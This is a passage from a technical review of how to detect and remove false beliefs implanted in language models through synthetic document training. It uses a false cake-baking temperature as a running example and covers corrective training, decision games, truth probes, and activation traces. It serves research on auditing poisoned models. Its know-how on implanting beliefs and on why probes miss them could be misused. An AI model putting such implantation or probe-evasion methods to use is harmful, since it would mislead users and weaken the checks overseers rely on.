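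| Llama 8B and Gemma 9B | 512,000 tokens, with 128 presentations per capital | 128,000 tokens | 12 of 12 true sentences in each | 11 and 12 of 12 false sentences |
| Qwen2.5-14B (medical advice) | 6,849 bad answers, mixed with ordinary chat | 1,712 good answers | Misalignment falls from 28.5% to 2.4% | Falls to 14.9% |

### What the right answer hides

The repair was incomplete even with a score of 165 out of 165. After all 2,048 updates, the corrected models' median margins were between 4.5 and 5.1, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 for clean controls given the same corrective training. Tian and Rizoiu average log probabilities over the tokens of each answer, so for a one-token answer, a margin of 4.5 would mean that the true capital is 90 times as probable as the false one, and a margin of 12.9 would mean that it is about 400,000 times as probable.

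Ordinary training may be a slow way to close such a gap. On the simplified formula above, raising the margin from 0 to 5 takes about 25 times as many steps as raising it from −5 to 0. This is because training on "350" pushes "450" down only in proportion to the probability that "450" still has, so the push becomes very weak once the false answer is rare. A clean control never learned to produce the false answer. Real training adjusts its step size and covers many different sentences, so the factor of 25 is only illustrative, but it suggests why a model could recover the right answer quickly and the original margin very slowly.

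Even after correction, the earlier false training had evidently left the association between a country and its false capital easier to use. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a fixed rule turns a model's yes-or-no answers about a capital into a choice among eight cities. When explicitly told to use the false capital, the corrected models chose it on 125 of 165 boards. The corrected clean controls, given the same instruction, chose it on 72.

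Without that instruction, the corrected models chose the right city on 82.7 percent of boards, down from 88.8 percent before correction. This drop is weaker evidence of residue, because only 31 of the 143 wrong choices were the false capital. The clean controls also had trouble after further training, with three of the six ending below 80 percent and one at exactly 80. Some of the loss may come from long training on a few short sentences, whether or not the model ever held a false belief. In a harsher version of the experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, correction restored the answers but left accuracy in the game near chance.

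A comparison between two named capitals is also a poor guide to what a model will write. On two kinds of open question, the corrected clean controls ranked the true capital higher in 64 of 66 cases, but only 15 of their written answers began with it. Another 39 began with a statement about another country. A developer who corrects a model this way could end up with one that ranks 350°F above 450°F but begins its answer to a question about cakes with a statement about bread.

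### Whether the corrected answer lasts

After correcting Llama and Gemma, Tian and Rizoiu trained them on another 512,000 tokens, four times the length of the correction, of text that did not mention the affected countries. Neither model gave a false capital on any of its 48 factual questions afterwards. The result comes from only one run per model and 12 facts, but it shows that a corrected answer can persist after training on the corrective documents stops.

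Later training on new facts may be a harder test. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and then asked about the first. The model answered 8 to 9 percent of the questions correctly when the later facts came as repeated sentences, and 44 to 48 percent when they came as varied examples. Repeated sentences also changed the weights more, which may explain part of the gap. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. A corrected model's grasp of the truth about cakes could likewise suffer if a developer later uses repeated sentences to teach it new facts.

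Le-Cascarino's reversal project is closer to the cake case because it uses SDF. Le-Cascarino first inserted false beliefs and then reversed them, as a project for an AI safety course run by BlueDot Impact. The project tracks how accurately the model distinguishes the true and false versions through both phases and compares the two paths for asymmetry. This is the right kind of comparison for finding out whether removal takes less training than insertion, but it covers only 34 eligible questions. An accuracy of 50 percent therefore has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, even if the questions are independent. Le-Cascarino also sorts the reversals by framing style, which leaves fewer questions in each group. The project can suggest which framing to test next, but it is too small to establish how much corrective training is needed.

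### When to stop

A model can give the right answer even after shifting far towards the false one, so checking answers alone is not enough to decide when to stop corrective training. After 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but its average margin in those cases had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15.

O'Neill and colleagues found something similar when they taught a model 20 facts in sequence. For earlier facts on which the model now failed every question, a median of 69 percent of the original gain in log probability remained. Over two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. A model that says 350°F after correction could likewise be repeating what it learned most recently while retaining much of what it learned earlier.

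A stopping rule should therefore compare the corrected model's margins with those of clean controls. Nobody has tested such a rule on an SDF belief, but for the 2,000 corrective documents suggested earlier, one could work as follows.

1. Train at least three clean controls with different random seeds, giving each the same SDF training as the implanted model but with true documents in place of the false ones. Then give the implanted model and every control the same corrective documents.
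2. Test all of them after 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 documents, using direct probes whose wording appears nowhere in the training text. Record the median margin and the lowest one, and read a sample of written answers.
3. Stop when the implanted model's median margin lies within the range of the controls, its lowest margin is positive, and its written answers are right.
4. Stop as well if doubling the number of documents closes less than a tenth of the remaining gap. Record that gap as residue, and do not count the belief as removed.

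Clean models differ, so the range of margins across several controls is a better target than a single number. In Tian and Rizoiu's three runs, the lowest control margin was 77 percent of the highest, so at least one clean model would have failed a test that required 90 percent of the highest margin. The controls also need to be trained on the corrective documents, since these can change their margins too.

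Suppose the three controls stay at 7, 8 and 9. The implanted model reaches a margin of 2.5 after 500 documents, 4.0 after 1,000 and 4.2 after 2,000. Its gap to the lowest control shrinks from 4.5 to 3.0 and then to 2.8. The last doubling closed only 7 percent of the remaining gap, so the developer should stop. The model was giving the right answer well before the 500th document.

Continued training can make a model worse at other tasks. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, a model's average score on unrelated mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81 to 62 percent after 20 facts, even with varied examples. In Tian and Rizoiu's single-run experiments on Qwen and SmolLM2, both correction and replay made the models worse at predicting text outside the training data. Fresh text on other subjects made Llama and Gemma better at this, so it makes sense to mix new web pages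 into the corrective documents and to test general ability at every checkpoint.

The rule has to include written answers because a positive margin does not guarantee a correct one. After false training and before any correction, Llama asserted a false capital 17 times in answer to one kind of question, and in 10 of those cases the true capital had the higher score. A restored margin also does not guarantee that the model will reason from the truth. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that SDF changed models' expressed dispositions more readily than it changed how they generalised from later training. A developer can use the margin on a direct probe to tell when more documents have stopped helping with the answer, but the bakery's maintenance budget needs a separate test.

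## Checking whether reasoning and decisions recover

A corrected model might give the right oven temperature, 350°F, every time and still plan a bakery badly. Slocum and colleagues tested for this kind of indirect use, but only in implanted models that had not been corrected. The best evidence on what happens after correction comes from a guessing game about capital cities in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. In one version of the experiment, corrective training restored the models' correct answers but made them much worse at the game.

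### How Guess the Capital works

In the game Guess the Capital, the trained model answers seven yes-or-no questions from memory, without seeing the board. A short program, the decoder, then applies a fixed rule to turn the answers into a choice of city, so the choice can change only if the answers change. The training text contains nothing about the game.

A board has eight city cards: the true capital, the false capital implanted by training, and six other capitals. Each card has a codeword of seven bits (0s and 1s), one for each question. Each question lists the four cities whose codewords have a 1 in that question's position and asks whether the capital is among them. The board below is invented, but its codewords follow the game's rules. The country is France, and the false capital is Berlin.

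| City | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (true) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin (false) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Madrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cairo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lima | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Question 1 asks whether the capital of France is one of Paris, Madrid, Cairo and Oslo. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, a model that uses the truth throughout answers 1010101, which is the codeword for Paris. The decoder picks the card whose codeword differs from the answers in the fewest positions. Any two codewords differ in four positions, so the decoder still picks the right card after a single mistake. If the model gets only question 5 wrong, its answers are 1010001, which is one position away from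 Paris and at least three from every other city.

Paris and Berlin have different bits on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. On the other three questions, the list contains both cities or neither, so the right answer is the same for both. Suppose the model answers questions 1, 2 and 5 as if the capital were Berlin, but question 6 as if it were Paris. Its answers are then 0110001, which differs from Berlin's bits in one position and from Paris's in three, so the decoder picks Berlin.

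If the model does this on questions 1 and 2 only, its answers are 0110101, which differs in two positions from each of the strings for Paris, Berlin and Lima. The decoder breaks ties using the model's confidence in each answer, so it picks Lima if the model was least sure about questions 4 and 7, where its answers differ from Lima's. A partly held false belief can therefore produce a choice that matches neither the truth nor the false belief.

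Small models often lean towards "true" or "false" whatever the question, so Tian and Rizoiu also ask about the four cities left off each list. For a group of cities $S$, let $\ell(S)$ be the log probability of "true" minus the log probability of "false" after the question about $S$. The probability of a yes to question $j$ is

$$p_j = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,\ell(S_j) - \ell(S_j^c)\,]\right),$$

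where $S_j^c$ is the group of four cities left off the list and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A value of at least one half counts as a yes. If a model favours "true" by 2 for the listed cities and by 3 for the others, then $p_j = \sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$, and the answer is no, even though the model preferred "true" both times.

### How much of the false belief reaches the game

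Before correction, the implanted false beliefs transferred surprisingly poorly to a game with questions about lists of cities. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per capital. The models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct comparisons. In the game, they chose it on only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of boards, which was 1.7 to 14.4 points more often than clean controls did. The larger number of options doesn't explain the drop. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, picked the false capital 94.5 percent of the time when asked to choose directly among all eight cities, but only 21.3 percent of the time in the game.

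Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.1 percent in the clean controls to 61.7 percent, a loss of 26.4 points. Its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points, and the rest of the added errors were other cities.

A model can answer a direct question about a fact correctly and still choose the false answer in the game. After training on 500 false statements per capital, Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave the right direct answer in 15 of 33 cases. In the game, it chose the false capital on 18 boards where its clean control chose the true one, and 12 of those boards involved facts it had answered correctly when asked directly. For the same facts, two clean models trained with different random seeds differed in this way on an average of 1.5 boards.

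### When false statements replace the true ones

In the correction experiment described earlier, where the corrected models preferred the truth in all 165 comparisons, the false training data still included 465 true statements about each capital. Tian and Rizoiu also ran a replacement study, in which they replaced every true statement about the affected capitals with a false one. They ran it three times on Qwen2.5-1.5B, each time with a different seed and a different set of 11 capitals. They created the false answers by rotating the true capitals among the countries, so each country's false capital was another country's real one.

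They then gave implanted models and clean controls 2,048 updates, or about 2.1 million tokens, of either corrective training or replay. After corrective training, the implanted models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of direct comparisons, which would count as a full repair in most audits. In the game, they chose the right city on 10.8 percent of boards, below the 12.5 percent expected from picking a card at random. Clean controls given the same corrective training scored 88.4 percent, so the residue on this test is 77.6 points.

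Some of that gap might come from further training of any kind. To separate the effect of the corrective text, Tian and Rizoiu compute

$$\Delta = (I_{c} - I_{r}) - (C_{c} - C_{r}).$$

$I$ is the implanted model's game accuracy in percent, and $C$ is the clean control's. The subscript gives the model's last training, $c$ for correction and $r$ for replay. The first bracket is how much better the implanted model plays after correction than after replay. The second bracket is the same difference for the control, and subtracting it removes any harm that the corrective text does to a model that never learned the falsehood. A negative result means that correction, relative to replay, hurt the implanted model's accuracy more than the control's.

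The three runs gave −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points, an average of −55.7. This contrast equals the gap between implanted and clean models after correction, minus the same gap after replay. The average gap after correction is 10.8 − 88.4 = −77.6, so the average gap after replay must be −77.6 − (−55.7) = −21.9. Implanted models therefore played about 22 points worse than clean ones even when the further training left out the affected countries.

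Across the three runs, corrected implanted models scored between 6.5 and 17.1 percent, and corrected clean controls scored between 82.9 and 94.5 percent. The gap between them after correction was therefore at least 82.9 − 17.1 = 65.8 points in every run. In the run with a contrast of −27.3, the gap after replay must have been at least 65.8 − 27.3 = 38.5 points, so replay alone did serious damage. In the other two runs, the same arithmetic puts the gap after replay at 21 points at most, so the corrective text caused most of the harm. False training seems to have left all three implanted models fragile, but they did not all break under the same kind of further training.

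### Damage or a lingering false belief

Before correction, the implanted models chose the right city on 81.1 to 93.5 percent of boards, so their decisions were mostly fine until the corrective training. *Misinformation Without Triggers* says that correction restores the answer "but not the decisions built on it", which makes it sound as if the false training had ruined the decisions and correction had merely failed to repair them.

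The corrected models' choices are also hard to reconcile with a lingering belief in the false capitals. They picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, compared with about 103 expected from random choice. On 696 boards, the model preferred the true capital in all five direct comparisons but still chose the wrong city.

The individual answers support the same conclusion. On the three questions per board where the true and false capitals are on the same side, the corrected models were right 39.1 percent of the time, compared with 86.1 percent for corrected clean controls. A model that believed Berlin was the capital would have no trouble with those questions. Overall, the corrected models said yes to 50.1 percent of the questions where yes was right and to 49.0 percent of those where no was right, so their answers were almost unrelated to the correct ones.

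Two of these figures, though, are oddly below chance. Coin flips would get half of the same-side questions right and would pick the false capital four times as often as the models did. Since overall accuracy was between 50 and 51 percent, the models must have been right on 58 to 60 percent of the questions that separate the two capitals. They did slightly better than chance when the false capital was on the wrong side, and clearly worse when it was on the correct side.

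A model would show this pattern if correction had taught it to reject any list that contains the false capital. On the French board, a model that always rejects Berlin's side answers 1001100, which gets all four separating questions right and the other three wrong. Those answers differ from Berlin's codeword in all seven positions and from every other card's in three, so the decoder finds a seven-way tie that excludes Berlin and gives Paris no advantage. The real models can have had at most a weak version of this tendency, mixed with a lot of noise, and Tian and Rizoiu did not test for it. If it is part of the explanation, the models were overcorrected, much as a model taught to avoid 450°F might wrongly advise against that temperature for bread.

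Another possibility is that the size of the change matters more than the falsehood. A clean control already gives the true capitals a high probability, so training on the corrective sentences barely changes its weights. An implanted model has to reverse 11 associations through repeated training on a few short sentences, and any change that large might damage its ability to use the facts. A control for this would need as much relearning without any falsehood. For example, researchers could teach a model the capitals of invented countries and later teach it that those countries had moved their governments. No such control exists yet, so the replacement study shows that the model's history matters, but not that the falsehood in that history causes the harm.

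### How far the result carries

The evidence is narrow because it comes from three runs of one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 825 boards are repeated measurements of those runs. Tian and Rizoiu had planned to test nine combinations, pairing each of three models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B) with each of three sets of facts (capitals, atomic numbers and US postal abbreviations). Before any training on falsehoods, all three clean models in a combination had to prefer the truth in at least 90 percent of direct comparisons and reach at least 80 percent in the game. Six combinations failed the game requirement and went no further.

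Of the remaining three, only Qwen on capitals kept its clean controls competent in the game. In Llama on capitals, all three corrected clean controls fell below 80 percent, and in Qwen on postal abbreviations, one did. When a model that never learned a falsehood also does badly in the game after corrective training, we can't attribute the poor scores of the models that did learn it to the falsehood.

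Models trained only on true statements did even worse on other tests of decisions. Tian and Rizoiu asked Llama and Gemma to say whether a country's capital was in group A or group B. Llama trained this way answered all 768 questions by repeating a passage of text, though it still answered every direct question about the capitals correctly. They also added 256 practice decisions about fictional places to Gemma's correction. Gemma then got both the facts and the resulting decisions right in 3 of 24 cases, compared with 7 of 24 with the facts alone. But this was a single run, and the starting model that had seen only true statements was already bad at the task. It got 32 of 96 decisions right, while Gemma without any of this training got 94.

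The result is also milder when the false training data keeps the true statements. In the study that kept them, the contrasts ranged from −3.6 to +30.9 points, so correction sometimes helped the implanted model more than the control. The two studies differ in other ways, and Tian and Rizoiu don't attribute the difference in results to the retained truths alone. An SDF corpus for the cake belief is closer to the replacement study in this respect, because every synthetic document presents 450°F as correct and only an occasional recipe among the ordinary web pages would give a different temperature.

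SDF also differs from both studies in how far the false belief spreads, which could matter more. The false capitals hardly affected the game, whereas SDF beliefs affect code, advice and estimates. A corrected SDF model might therefore keep some false inferences that the capital models never had. On the other hand, varied documents teach a model to use a fact as well as state it, so varied corrective documents may do less harm than a few sentences repeated for two million tokens. The 10.8 percent result is therefore a poor prediction for a model corrected on a good library of true documents. But the replacement study does show that a near-perfect score on direct probes is not evidence that the model can still reason with the fact.

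### When a false number fades

Tian and Rizoiu also studied real misinformation from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for all kinds of fire offences and charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained small Qwen models on the misleading posts, corrected versions of the posts, or neutral text, mixed into ordinary background text, with three runs of each kind. The experiment does not test correction, because they did not first implant the claim and then train it away.

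Models that read the misleading posts gave the false figure of 183 people charged in 22 of 48 replies at an early training checkpoint, but in only 3 by the end. Tian and Rizoiu then applied a fixed rule to each reply, checking whether the reported number was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both thresholds. Wrong outcomes rose during training from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Of the 22 early replies that gave 183, 15 changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds, so those outcomes stayed wrong.

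The misleading posts account for only some of the wrong decisions. Many of the others come from small models' poor grasp of an obscure statistic. Models that read neutral text also drifted towards 133, and they ended with 68 wrong outcomes of 96. Models that read the corrected posts ended with 48, and no model of any kind reported 24 at the end.

The claim that people had been arrested for arson persisted more clearly. When asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, models that had read the misleading posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected posts. Only 7 of the 15 answers included the number 183. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Models asserted arrests in 58.3 percent of answers after reading passages that mentioned arson arrests, even with the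 correct number, 24, but in none after reading passages that gave 183 and described the people as charged.

Searching a corrected model's answers for "450" could miss remaining effects of the false belief. The model might recommend 425°F, which is still too hot for most cakes, or it might give 350°F but still say that professional bakers want a dark crust.

### Running indirect tests on a corrected SDF model

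Slocum and colleagues report results on downstream tasks, causal implications and Fermi estimates for models with beliefs implanted by SDF. Tian and Rizoiu report decisions after correction, but their models were trained on short statements. Neither paper reports indirect tests on a corrected SDF model. Le-Cascarino's reversal project corrected SDF beliefs, but it measured how well the model distinguished the true version from the false one. The procedure below is therefore a proposal that combines the first two papers' methods.

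A developer needs at least four kinds of model: implanted and clean, each after correction and after replay. The developer can then apply the contrast formula to any test. Suppose the implanted model's answers fit the truth 70 percent of the time after correction and 30 percent after replay, while the clean model scores 90 percent after both. The contrast is +40 points, so correction helped a lot. But the corrected implanted model still scores 20 points below the corrected clean model, and this gap is the residue. Developers should report both the contrast and the residue for at least three training runs.

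The questions have to be about the consequences deliberately left out of the corrective documents. Smart-oven code and kitchen safety, two of Slocum and colleagues' examples, are unsuitable because the corpus suggested earlier covers both. The table lists alternatives.

| Test | Question for the cake belief | Sign of a surviving false belief | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write a program that estimates a cake shop's electricity use | The program assumes ovens at 450°F | It has no oven temperature, or uses an absurd one |
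| Causal implication | Can a cake shop line its tins with ordinary baking parchment? | A warning that the paper will scorch at normal cake temperatures | Advice that contradicts itself or has nothing to do with heat |
| Fermi estimate | What does a bakery spend on oven maintenance each year? | Shorter oven life and a higher total than clean controls give | Totals scattered far more widely than the controls' |

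The last column is there because Slocum and colleagues, in the replacement study, discard answers that fit neither version of the claim. That is reasonable when the aim is to see which version a model prefers, but in Guess the Capital the same rule would discard every board on which the model chose some other city. The corrected models chose the true capital on about 89 boards and the false one on 25, so they would appear to be right 78 percent of the time instead of 10.8 percent. After correction, the developer should count answers that fit neither version as a separate category and compare their frequency with that in clean controls.

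The judge's instructions also need to change. For causal implications, Slocum and colleagues tell the judge model to treat an answer that doesn't mention the false claim as agreeing with the truth. For Fermi estimates, they tell it that leaning toward the false claim doesn't count as believing it unless the answer contains specific false details. These rules guard against overstating how well a false belief was implanted, but they would overstate how well it was removed. A model that had learned not to mention 450°F would pass even if its budgets still assumed hotter ovens. A better test would give the judge unlabeled pairs of answers, one from the corrected model and one from a corrected clean control, and ask which assumes a hotter oven. If the belief is gone, the judge should pick the corrected model about half the time.

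The final numbers in Fermi estimates can be compared without a judge, but a reliable comparison takes many samples. In one set of transcripts, Slocum and colleagues asked for the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. A model trained to believe in an invented psychological effect among traders estimated about 66 million dollars. A model whose prompt told it to believe in the same effect estimated 23 million, almost the same as a model whose answer didn't use the claim. So a threefold difference between single estimates can have little to do with the belief. If individual estimates typically vary by a factor of two, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent difference requires about 110 estimates from each model.

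A model's answer can also depend on whether it has to state the affected fact first. Tian and Rizoiu asked models implanted with false beliefs about capitals which currency is used in a country's capital. When asked only for the currency, one model correctly gave the Chilean peso for Chile, but when asked to name the capital first, it said Berlin and then gave the euro. Across 231 questions of this kind, models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they gave only the answer. Nobody has repeated this test after correcting the false belief. For the cake belief, the developer could ask for the maintenance budget once directly and once after the model has written down how hot the ovens run.

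When a corrected model fails, the developer can ask the same question again with the true fact in the prompt. Tian and Rizoiu tried this on one corrected model from the study that retained true statements. In the game, it made 43 of 55 choices correctly without the fact, all 55 with it, and 44 with an irrelevant fact. So that model could reason from the fact but was not reliably recalling it. A model that still failed with the fact in the prompt would have lost a more general ability, and training on more documents about cakes would probably not restore it.

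The developer should also run the same tests before correction, since the false training may have caused some of the loss. Interpreting any loss also requires a clean control. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, training on a false claim about a capital lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 4.4 points, but the same kind of training on a true claim lowered it by 4.1.

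Such broad tests also can't replace questions about the consequences of the affected fact. Tian and Rizoiu taught the same model that the spleen is on the right side of the body, and it gave the false answer on all 12 targeted probes. Only two of MMLU's 14,042 questions are about the spleen's location, and the model answered both correctly.

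## Checking the model's internal representations

Two models can give identical answers about cakes while processing the question differently internally. A developer who wants to remove every trace of the false belief therefore has to examine activations as well as text. Researchers have several ways to do this, but no one seems to have published measurements of a model's internals after corrective training. *Misinformation Without Triggers* had suitable models, including corrected clean controls, but reports only their answers and decisions. The findings below come from uncorrected models, so applying them to corrected models is inference.

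### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own activation, a list of numbers $h$ that is often thousands of entries long. A truth probe turns one of these lists into a probability that a statement is true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $w \cdot h$ is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. To fit $w$ and $b$, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false and record the activations at the last token. A simpler version, the mass-mean probe, sets $w$ to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Neither method changes the language model.

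The probe should be trained on statements unrelated to the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues used 200 statements that sort real entities into categories, for example that a Colombian airline is a company (true) or a plant (false). They then attached each answer in turn to two-choice questions about each implanted fact, making one statement for 350°F and one for 450°F. A question counts towards the implanted belief only if the probe classifies the 450°F statement as true and the 350°F statement as false.

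SDF models scored high on this measure for most facts, though not for the most egregious ones. Where scores were high, the probe classified the false claim as true and the original truth as false after SDF.

Corrective training has to reverse both changes, but this score could be zero when only one has been reversed. If the corrected model represented both temperatures as true, for example, no question would count towards the implanted belief, even though the model would still represent 450°F as right. A developer should therefore report the results for the two statements separately.

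Prompted models also scored high on the probe, although they tended to abandon the same claims under pressure. When Slocum and colleagues added the system prompt that warns of false training, scores fell more for prompted models than for SDF models. A corrected model's score might also depend on the prompt, so it makes sense to test the model with and without that warning.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that these probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than truth. Likelihood is a serious alternative here because corrective documents are designed to make "350°F" more probable. A probe can also fail on a new text format. When Slocum and colleagues applied theirs to chat transcripts, even the original model seemed to hold many of the false beliefs. *When Role-playing* checked for this problem by training a probe on plain text and testing it on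 statements in chat format. The probability that a random true statement scored above a random false one was 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen3 8B, so those probes did work on the new format.

### The same answer with different beliefs underneath

*Knowingly Wrong* turns probe scores into a margin that researchers can compare across facts:

$$B = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\text{SD}_{\text{control}}}.$$

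$B$ is the difference between the average probe score for statements of the true fact and the average for statements of the false one, divided by the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. A large positive $B$ in a model trained on the false fact means that the model still represents the truth, regardless of its output.

The paper trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent news events. When the data came from instructions to assert the false version, every model asserted it, but $B$ varied widely between facts. Models with higher $B$ tended to be more misaligned, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of test questions. Data that described a coherent false world, which is closer to SDF, made $B$ negative for most facts.

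If models that give the same wrong answer can differ this much, models that give the same right answer probably can too. A corrected model could output 350°F with $B$ near zero, the reverse of the mismatch in *Knowingly Wrong*. It is unknown whether this reversed mismatch would also cause misalignment.

Answer margins also can't replace the probe, because the two can disagree. In the paper's experiments on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, the fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers but still preferred the right ones in multiple-choice questions. The truth probe, however, became less accurate at telling the wrong answers from the truth.

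Sutradhar and Roger's method needs no labelled statements. They take activations from the middle layers and translate them into words with a Jacobian lens, a linear map that estimates how an activation will affect the model's final output. They then measure how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appear. In SDF models based on Qwen3-8B, these words appeared for false facts in general, but not for the fact in the model's own training documents. After correction, a developer could give the model text that asserts 450°F and check whether the words appear as strongly as in a clean control.

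### Searching for any difference at all

A standard truth probe uses only the direction that separates ordinary truths from ordinary falsehoods, so it would miss an implanted falsehood that differs from real knowledge in some other way. Slocum and colleagues therefore also trained adversarial probes to find any direction that distinguishes implanted falsehoods from real knowledge.

They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 facts, then tested it on the remaining one. They labeled the implanted falsehoods as false, so the probe can use any feature that distinguishes them, as long as that feature generalizes to the held-out fact.

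| Class of false fact | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | Mostly classifies the claim as true | Misses every fact |
| Before knowledge cutoff | Mostly classifies the claim as true | Misses three of five |
| Subtle | Mostly classifies the claim as true | Detects the falsehoods |
| Egregious | Does not classify the most egregious claims as true | Detects the falsehoods |

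The implanted true facts prevent the probe from succeeding merely by detecting synthetic training. When Slocum and colleagues left those facts out, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff, so SDF evidently changes the model's representations in ways unrelated to truth.

Even with the true facts included, detecting a claim didn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved it. Slocum and colleagues broke down an adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, each tending to respond to a recognisable theme. Some of the probe's features responded, as expected, to conspiracy theories and false geography. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to things being normal rather than surprising. This last kind may have appeared because the synthetic documents often used words of surprise. A probe could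 therefore single out the 450°F claim because of how the documents presented it, even if the model fully believed it.

### Where in the model the answer changes

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts, with false statements making up between 10 and 100 percent of it. They then measured how far the true answer was ahead of the false one at each layer. To do this, they used the logit lens, which converts the activation after each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last.

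With 10 percent false statements, the true answer still led by 3 to 4 points on average in the late layers. With 50 percent, the false answer led by about 1.5 points at layer 36, and with 100 percent it led by about 7.3. The damage was mostly in layers 25 to 36, but the layer where the false answer overtook the true one varied by fact. This happened as early as layer 9 in a question about zebras and okapis, and only after layer 26 in one about cheetahs and tigers.

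Churina and colleagues also replaced the implanted model's activation at the end of the question with the clean model's. This restored the preference for the truth in up to 56.8 percent of cases. It worked best in late layers and helped less when the false preference was strong. The advantage of late layers comes partly from the method, because few layers remain after a late one, so replacing its activation comes close to replacing the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the truth survives intact in the earlier layers.

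If false training acts mostly on late layers, corrective training might too. A false answer that had taken hold in earlier layers could then still rank above the true one in the middle layers and fall below it only in the last ones. The model would answer 350°F, and a developer who looked only at the output would miss this. Running the logit lens on the corrected model and on a clean control that had also received the corrective training would reveal it.

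### Traces of the training topic

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this by running a model before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 pieces of web text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they took the difference

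$$\delta_j = h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}$$

in the middle layer and averaged it over all the texts. To find out what the average contained, they inserted it into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a word, and recorded which words came out. They also added it to the model's activations while the model was writing, which is known as steering.

For the cake belief in Gemma 3 1B, the most probable word was "Culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

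Minder and colleagues gave such results to a language-model agent and asked it to identify the training topic without hints. The agent could also try five prompts on the models. It identified the broad topic or objective for 91 percent of 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which were SDF models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The agent given the results was less successful at identifying details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for only 30 percent of the models.

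An agent that identifies "cake baking" as the topic still doesn't know which baking temperature the model believes is correct. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the implanted topic, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. Their answers therefore showed that the topic was prominent in the model, but not whether the model believed the information.

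The trace is also easy to weaken. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with varying amounts of web text. Adding one web page for every ten documents made the trace much harder to read. With equal amounts, the agents' average grade was never above 2. Belief held up fairly well in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, but it fell noticeably in Llama 3.2 1B. The standard SDF recipe already includes an equal share of web text, so a model can hold an implanted belief with hardly any readable trace of the topic. Finding no trace after correction would therefore not show that the belief was gone.

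Finding a trace would not show that the belief had survived, either. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting, since a model can predict documents about cakes better if it always treats cake-related text as slightly more likely. When they removed the trace, the models became worse at predicting the synthetic documents, and two of three became better at predicting web text. Corrective documents are also about cakes and would encourage the same overfitting. The trace also mainly reflects recent narrow training, since the SDF topic remained just as identifiable when the comparison was with a version from before the model's chat training. A trace in a corrected model may therefore come mainly from the correction, which is its most recent narrow training.

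### Traces of when a fact was learned

Activations can also show the order in which a model was trained on different facts. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, gave 16,000 famous people made-up names, divided them into six groups, and trained Llama-3.2-1B on facts about one group after another. A probe could distinguish names in the first group from names in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, including names the probe was not trained on.

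Retraining on one group moved it to the "most recent" end of the scale. The order was hard to erase. After 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, the probe's accuracy was still about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

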